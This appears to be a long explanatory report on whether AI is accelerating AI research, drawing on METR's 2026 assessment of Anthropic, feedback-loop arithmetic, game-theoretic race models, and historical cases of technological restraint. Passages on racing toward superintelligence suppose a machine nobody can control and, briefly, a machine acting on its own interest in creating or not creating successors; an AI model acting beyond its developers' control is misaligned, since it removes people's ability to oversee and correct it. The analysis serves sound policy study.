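These figures don't measure how fast the models themselves are improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the amount of compute used for different kinds of training, measurements of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

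METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's system card, a technical report that accompanies a model's release. Including the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9.

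METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

It is harder to establish how much of this is due to AI. METR was confident that training compute hadn't begun to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought that other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant, not by doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

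AI progress can almost double in pace for reasons other than AI's help with research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its own index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI could do very little research. A faster rise in scores therefore isn't enough to show that AI caused it, and METR's figure of 80 per cent depends on its interviews and on internal evidence that the public can't see.

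There are several other possible causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI was speeding up its own development, because Mythos was a single data point that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain. METR had later and better data, including on compute, so its finding carries more weight. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that another description also fits the points quite well. Scores may have jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then risen 1.63 times as fast as before. The lasting speed-up would then be smaller than METR's estimate, because the jump happened only once.

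METR said its estimate could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had recently increased again, and because the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

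Readers can't weigh most of these possibilities. METR gave Anthropic a full account of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This reason is plausible, but it would also have applied to evidence that weakened METR's conclusion.

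There are also reasons to trust METR's judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It has also criticised Anthropic before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also began by thinking that a substantial acceleration would be surprising, because with diminishing returns it would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input.

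### Does Anthropic disagree?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Six weeks later, METR estimated a factor of about 2.

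The two findings are compatible, because METR's estimate covers the whole acceleration and Anthropic's covers only AI's part in it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, then AI alone would have raised it to about 1.72. METR also had newer models to work with, and it measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's test concerns capabilities overall.

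That test comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic uses the phrase "dramatic acceleration" for a threshold with two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the increase came from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

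Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" it. They differ partly because the conditions are open to interpretation. "Plausibly attributable" doesn't require AI to have caused the whole doubling, so AI's contribution could be a factor of 1.72 and still count. But the threshold uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, which makes it harder to reach than if the baseline were the average of an unusually slow period.

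Anthropic's public wording in August also made the gap look larger than it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, in which the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

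Anthropic and METR disagree very little about the size of the speed-up. Whether it counts as a doubling matters for Anthropic's rules, but speed-ups of 1.9 times and 2.1 times would be almost equally good evidence about an intelligence explosion.

### Can anyone outside see an acceleration?

Public measures have looked much steadier. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. By dprkay's reading, METR's graph of Anthropic's models shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the trend before October 2025 was about 15 points a year. The two indexes may not use quite the same scale, but the difference between their recent rates is large.

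Much of the difference could come from unreleased models. Epoch can score only the models it has access to, while METR's data included three that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could instead fit one large jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The indexes also measure different things. Epoch's frontier is the best score from any company, so one company could speed up for a while by catching up with its rivals without moving the frontier any faster. If Anthropic's acceleration is real and lasting, the public index should rise faster once the company releases its new models.

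METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, can't settle the question. It is the length of task that an AI completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because its current tasks don't measure longer horizons reliably. The measure therefore reached its limit partway through the year in which Anthropic seems to have sped up.

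A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that the recent doubling time was three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and that this faster pace began in early 2024. The post also warned that the pace might be temporary and that METR's tasks cover only coding, which AI companies focus on. An AI that can do a 16-hour programming task may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question.

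### Naam against Patel

The technology writer Ramez Naam used similar public evidence in September to argue that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Smith summarises the argument on his blog, Noahpinion. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and acceleration will need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. In a later post, he added that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

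METR's findings weaken some of this. Naam's claim that progress hadn't accelerated was reasonable on the public evidence, but the internal evidence suggests that it had, at least at one company. Anthropic also seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. The limits on automation are a weaker objection to the speed-up than they appear, because AI can make researchers faster by helping them with every short piece of work. They are a better objection to an explosion, because while people have to join the pieces together, their speed limits the pace, however fast AI completes each one.

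Dwarkesh Patel expects that limit to disappear soon, because he thinks AI can practise research thousands of times with a computer checking the results, as it did with mathematics. In 2023, he notes, a language model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, by his account, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. He says both fields reward persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. Once AI matched the best human researchers, it could also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for training its successors.

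The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested pose a problem for this argument. They could do the engineering, which fits Patel's account, but they had no automatic way to check whether their results were convincing. Patel could reply that AI research does have a final test, since developers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model. They can do this for many improvements, but tests of large models are too slow for an AI to practise on thousands of them. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that researchers can test on small models and then transfer to large ones.

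### Is the speed-up growing?

METR's result doesn't settle the dispute, because two straight lines, one about twice as steep as the other, fit its data well. Those lines show a single change of pace, whereas in an explosion the slope would keep rising. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign of an obstacle that would halt progress over the next 12 months, and saw a significant risk that progress would speed up further. But it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation, and said it wasn't confident.

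In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

The link from capability to labour now looks much stronger to Davidson, while his view of the link from labour to effort has changed only slightly. If Anthropic has already doubled its pace through extra labour, then extra researchers can be useful even when the supply of compute is fixed, contrary to what Whitfill and Wu's lowest estimate implied. But a shortage of compute could still hold research back later, which Davidson always considered more likely. The link from effort to capability also seems a little stronger,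 because some recent progress came from methods that made further gains easier, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

His analysis creates a difficulty for anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration. They need another explanation, and if it is that ideas have become easier to find, that also makes the loop stronger. They can avoid this difficulty by arguing that the acceleration was a one-time gain or isn't real.

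A loop can speed up research a good deal and still be too weak to explode. Cunningham and colleagues' September figures, a gain of 9 per cent in research productivity for each point on the index against the 15 per cent that an explosion needs, give the loop about 0.6 of the necessary strength. Suppose that people and chips would produce one unit of progress without any help from AI. That unit improves AI enough to produce another 0.6 of a unit, which leads to another 0.36, and so on:

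1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5

Progress would eventually become two and a half times as fast as without AI. It would then speed up further only if the numbers of people and chips grew faster. In general, a feedback loop of strength s multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s) if s is less than 1.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace (without AI's help = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
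| 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

Naam thought the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to explode, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. On that view, AI should never speed up progress by more than about a quarter. METR's central estimates imply that AI has already sped it up by 70 or 80 per cent. If METR is right, either Naam's figure is too low or AI has provided a one-time boost that will fade as researchers use up the easy gains. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is easily consistent with METR's result and does not imply an explosion.

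If the pace has settled, METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, with AI causing 80 per cent of the increase, corresponds to a loop strength between about 0.2 and 0.6, but there is no reason to think it has. A loop stronger than 1 would also pass through 1.9 times the old rate as it accelerated, so one year of data can't distinguish the early stages of an explosion from a speed-up that will level off.

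To decide between Naam and Patel, researchers would need to measure how much each new model speeds up research when compute stays the same. A laboratory could randomly assign its researchers to teams with equal budgets for experiments, then give some teams the newest model and others last year's. After a few months, it could compare how much each team had reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether each further point on the index adds 9 per cent to research productivity, 15 per cent, or a smaller amount each time.

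Anthropic or OpenAI could publish the percentages without revealing the methods behind them. Until one of them does, the next best evidence is the slope of the AECI for models that finish training in 2027. If compute and staff keep growing at their usual rates and the loop has a strength of 0.6, the slope should be at most about two and a half times its old value. If it instead passes three times the old value and then four, Patel will have the stronger case.

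## Why do some say it cannot be prevented?

Even if the feedback loop in AI research proves strong enough for an explosion, people could in principle refuse to complete it. Vinge thought no such refusal would last. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He knew of fictional bans on thinking machines, such as the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, but expected any real ban to fail.

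Vinge gave his reasons in a single paragraph and left some of the steps unstated. In full, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superhuman machine intelligence is possible by at least one route.
2. Every advance in automation gives whoever makes it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. Many people, companies and countries are able to take the next step.
4. If some of them forbid it, by law or by custom, others will take it first.
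5. So if superhuman intelligence can happen, it will.

The conclusion still depends on the singularity being possible, and Vinge did not specify what he meant by "can." A machine may be physically possible but too difficult for any real laboratory to build.

### Related arguments

Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence also make it harder to prevent, because a government that blocks one leaves three open. He thought that intelligence amplification was "proceeding very naturally", and that most of the people working on it didn't recognise it as such. His examples included software that helps people make decisions, portable computers and the internet. It is hard to imagine a government banning all of these. But some routes are much faster than others. If machine learning would lead to superintelligence in ten years and brain implants in a hundred, a ban on machine learning would delay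 superintelligence by ninety years. A limit on computing power would also slow every route except the biological one.

Bostrom proposed a much broader principle, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Even if nobody funds research on a certain machine, it becomes easier to build as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a tiny effort is enough or someone reaches the same capability another way. Funding decisions therefore affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do.

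Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to build, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who accepts the conjecture is assuming that no such ban will last. The conjecture also includes no date, and Bostrom noted that people may obtain a capability without using it.

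How long a ban would last depends on whether its yearly chance of failing rises or falls. If a worldwide ban had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would probably fail within 35 years and would have an 87 per cent chance of failing within a century. If the yearly chance started at 2 per cent but fell by a tenth every year, the ban would have only an 18 per cent chance of ever failing. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the yearly chance would rise, because cheaper computers and better knowledge would let smaller and smaller groups build the forbidden machine. To last, a ban would have to become stricter over time or extend to the computers themselves.

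Writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will develop, and in roughly what order. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. Their subject is AI that can do every job, rather than an intelligence explosion, but such AI could also do AI research.

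Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and his co-authors estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add that the Aztecs, who had no contact with Europe, developed irrigation, currency, a tax bureaucracy and professional armies much as the Spanish did.

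Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but he points out that people could have pushed the carts. The example shows that a society can leave a useful invention unused. It is weaker evidence against Vinge's argument, which concerns what happens when competitors adopt an invention, because the Aztecs had no rivals with carts until the Spanish arrived.

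Simultaneous discovery shows that stopping one inventor would achieve little. If Hall had never invented his process for making aluminium, the world would still have had Héroult's. But nobody had forbidden either man to work on aluminium, so we can't infer from their case whether an invention could be stopped if every government tried.

Barnett and colleagues also narrow their claim to technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages. This excludes nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, which they think would take decades to bring benefits. Drago calls the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up can't have been decisive. The objection is fair if they judge technologies only in hindsight, but they could avoid it by naming the decisive ones in advance, as they have done with AI.

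The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed a milder version of Vinge's argument in November 2026, writing that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it is going to happen. He thinks that people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but could not halt it completely, and that slowing it down would achieve little. He estimates that if progress went half as fast, an explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037, and one due in 2028 would come in 2030. The arithmetic is about right, but the delay would achieve little only if governments did nothing useful with the extra years. They might use the time to work out how to inspect one another's data centres, which would make a complete halt more feasible.

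### Is it always worth racing?

Vinge assumed that every advance in automation benefits whoever makes it, which is plausible for machines that do what their owners want. But he also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, whoever built such a machine first would gain no advantage from it and would have as much to fear as their rivals.

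Vernor Vinge expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". If every earlier step benefits whoever takes it and nobody can tell which step will trigger the event, competitors may go too far even though all of them would rather stop short. Their choices will depend on how likely they think they are to lose control.

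Game theory can make this more precise. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example of an ordinary arms race. Building the weapons costs 1, and a country that has them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. Each pair below lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

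A does better by building, whether B holds back (1 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −2). The same is true for B, so both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument is about the same situation. The term is applied to AI in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

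Even here, the two countries could both hold back if each was likely to catch the other cheating early enough to build weapons too. Suppose the chance of catching a cheat in time is d. A country that cheats gets 1 if it isn't caught in time and −1 if it is, which averages 1 − 2d. If d is more than a half, the average is below zero, and the country would do better to hold back.

Now suppose the race is to build a superintelligence, and there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody can control it, whether one country races or both. If nobody can control it, each country's payoff is −10. Otherwise, the payoffs are the same as before. A country that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5.

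| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −6, −4.5 |
| **A races** | −4.5, −6 | −5.5, −5.5 |

Country A now does better by holding back if B does too, but slightly better by racing if B races, because it at least avoids defeat if the machine turns out to be controllable. So mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

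With these payoffs, A should hold back unless it thinks there is more than a 90 per cent chance that B is racing. A needs much more confidence in B if the machine is easier to control:

| Chance of losing control | A should hold back if the chance that B is racing is |
|---|---|
| 5% | (A should race in any case) |
| 10% | Below 10% |
| 20% | Below 60% |
| 50% | Below 90% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why inspections could matter so much. When the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, each country has to be at least 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same, and rivals seldom trust each other that much without proof. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI make verification a key part of their proposed agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous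 AI research. A shared view of the danger matters too. If one government puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent and the other at 50, the first will race even if it knows that the second is holding back.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when a catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize. The argument holds if the rival is certain to race, since the danger then exists anyway. But if the rival is holding back, a country that races creates the danger for everyone, itself included. Fear of defeat does make restraint more fragile. If the loss from defeat in the example were 8 instead of 2, A should race if it thought B was more than 56 per cent likely to be racing, rather than more than 90 per cent.

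### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

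The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If they all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon), raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

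s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety. The next table gives the chance of a disaster when μ is 1, using the paper's formulas for this case and two others.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
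| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so does having more teams. Surprisingly, knowing about each other's capabilities also makes it more likely. When every team has this knowledge, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the runner-up, so it takes large risks in a close race. This complicates the case for inspections, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is obeying an agreement may also reveal how close behind that rival is.

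Vinge expected competition to have a similar effect. He thought any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous versions.

In the model, no team can stay out of the race and somebody always builds the AI, so it can't show that a race is inevitable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams make the race safer by merging, building trust, and agreeing to take more precautions than each would choose alone.

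### From one actor to all of them

Most of these arguments show that no single actor can prevent superintelligence by holding back, but all actors together may be able to. A Swede who began driving on the right in 1966 would soon have caused a crash, but in September 1967 the whole country switched from the left to the right in one morning because the government had organised the change. A halt to AI would be much harder to organise, because a company that secretly carried on might hope to gain a great deal, whereas no Swede had anything to gain by staying on the left.

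Vinge considered joint action, and wrote that progress would continue even if *all* governments feared it, because whoever forbids an advance lets someone else get it first. If every government enforced the same ban, that someone would have to be a company or a group working in secret. His argument then requires that they could take the next step while every government was trying to stop them. Vinge once imagined a single research group bringing about the singularity with one successful experiment. Today the most capable systems come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so this part of his argument is weaker than it may have seemed in 1993. It would be stronger if better software let small groups do the same work on ordinary computers.

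A defender of Vinge can reply that governments will never agree on a ban, or that some will cheat. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about politics and doesn't follow from the nature of technology. People would have to test it against the record of past bans and the pauses at AI companies in 2026.

### Would anyone want to stop?

Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. Vinge in effect argues that competition will always motivate them. Chalmers is less sure, because he thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational. As the singularity draws closer, most people might not want human-level AI, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it. But he also thinks it far from obvious that anything would prevent it.

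Designers could also make the machines unwilling to create successors, or a machine above human level might realize that creating a still more intelligent one would not be in its interests. Someone who thinks the singularity is inevitable could answer that one machine with a strong desire to create better ones would be enough to bring it about. Chalmers accepted this if that machine came first, but he thought that if others already existed, they might be able to control it.

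When Chalmers spoke to cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, they discussed whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they wouldn't, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first.

This is Vinge's argument again, from people who might have to advise on such a decision. But they considered only what the United States would do by itself, not what it might agree with its rivals. Their reasoning also depends on who builds the AI, because, as Chalmers explained, the American government would see Chinese AI+ as far riskier than its own. That difference would hardly matter if neither country could control the machine.

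### Can belief in inevitability make it come true?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by building whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Two countries that would both prefer to hold back will race if each is convinced that the other will, so someone who persuades them that a race is inevitable can cause one.

Drago makes a similar accusation against Mechanize. He argues that progress in AI depends on a few talented researchers. By his account, Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and raised its offer when he refused. Drago thinks AI might develop differently if enough of these researchers chose to build tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. Mechanize therefore needs them, in his view, to believe that full automation is coming whatever they do. Its essay does end by inviting software engineers to apply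 for a job.

Drago adds that people who truly believed automation was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. He compares those who work toward it anyway to John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided whom to save but preached incessantly to convert people. But someone can consistently hasten an event that would happen anyway, and Barnett and colleagues give a reason to do so. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about, and they want to hasten it because they expect it to lead to medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

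But if bringing a good outcome forward by a year is worthwhile, delaying a dangerous one by a year may be too. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", argues that speeding up development leaves society less time to prepare, and that people who speed it up shouldn't pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity". Its example is the British Empire, which was bound to break up eventually. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

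Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he added that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to influence how it begins. He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that it may not be clear which push is right.

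## Have societies held back powerful technology before, and could they here?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people have chosen to leave plenty of tempting technologies alone. If so, that counts against Vinge's view that no law or custom could hold back a technology that gives its makers an advantage. One of her examples is that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year, for more than 25 years, until 2006.

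Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, a set of notes on Grace's essay, Matuschak highlights the double standard of researchers who are ambitious enough to try to build a godlike machine but become very unambitious when someone suggests delaying it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. AI differs slightly because developers who fear losing control of it also have a selfish reason to hold back.

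Four cases help show when restraint works. The important facts in each are how much people gave up, who could have gone ahead anyway, how anyone would have found out, and how long the restraint lasted.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. They had needed 277 attempts to produce her. Many countries soon banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has never passed a federal ban. In 2002 a company founded by a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned girl, but it offered no evidence. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

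Cloning a person may be possible, but there is little reason to do it. In 2013 a team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and in 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys. But a human clone would start as a baby and take twenty years to grow up, most infertile couples have other options, and a clone would not help an army win a war. Many fertility clinics could have tried, and one might have done so in secret. But a clinic that wanted fame or customers would have had to announce the birth, and a DNA test could then have checked the claim.

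In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most of his colleagues considered the work unethical, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. One ambitious scientist can therefore break a norm against making gene-edited babies, but few scientists seem to have wanted to follow him.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated an easy way to splice genes into bacteria, which then copied them. Some of their colleagues worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows,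 every laboratory complied.

The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They wanted the riskier experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The following year the American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants.

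Gene splicing was valuable enough to create an industry later, but the scientists gave up only a few months of it. At most a few hundred laboratories could have broken the agreement. Most of them depended on public grants, and biologists get no credit for a discovery unless they publish it, so cheating in secret would have been pointless.

Compliance weakened a little once the research could make money. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and started again with approved material, and the journal *Science* reported the breach later that year. By then fears were fading, and regulators soon began to relax the rules.

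Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause with a definite purpose, but not for giving up a technology, which the scientists there never intended to do.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Cheap biological weapons were likely to help poorer countries more, so giving them up seemed to be in America's interest. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned their development, production and stockpiling but provided for no routine inspections.

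The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and, at about the same time, began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

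The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Ken Alibek, former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, either side could believe this even if the other was complying. In a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, that belief is enough to start an arms race.

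The ban still had some effect. Most countries never built such weapons, and there is no good evidence that any country has used them in a major war since. But the ban mainly restrained governments that saw little value in the weapons.

### Nuclear power

Some countries gave up far more by rejecting nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against switching on a reactor they had already built. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and Germany did so in 2023. Economists who studied the German closures put their cost at billions of euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by the extra air pollution from coal.

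In the United States, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many people against reactors. Nuclear power's decline there also had economic causes. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and costs kept rising.

No treaty obliged other countries to follow Germany in giving up nuclear power. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more of them than any other country. The world's reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2024. Reactors are easy to see, but there is no promise to enforce if a country never agreed not to build them. Germany could tolerate other countries' reactors because they give a neighbour cleaner electricity, some of which Germany can buy, but not the power to conquer Germany.

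### What separates success from failure?

| Case | Advantage given up | Who could break ranks | How others would find out | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Many fertility clinics | DNA tests, if the clinic sought publicity | Almost 30 years so far |
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but for a few months | A few hundred laboratories | Published papers | 7 months, then safety rules |
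| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Most industrial countries | Mostly through defectors | Since 1969 in the US; the USSR cheated from the start |
| Nuclear power | Large, with substitutes | Any country, quite legally | Satellites and the naked eye | Decades in some countries, never worldwide |

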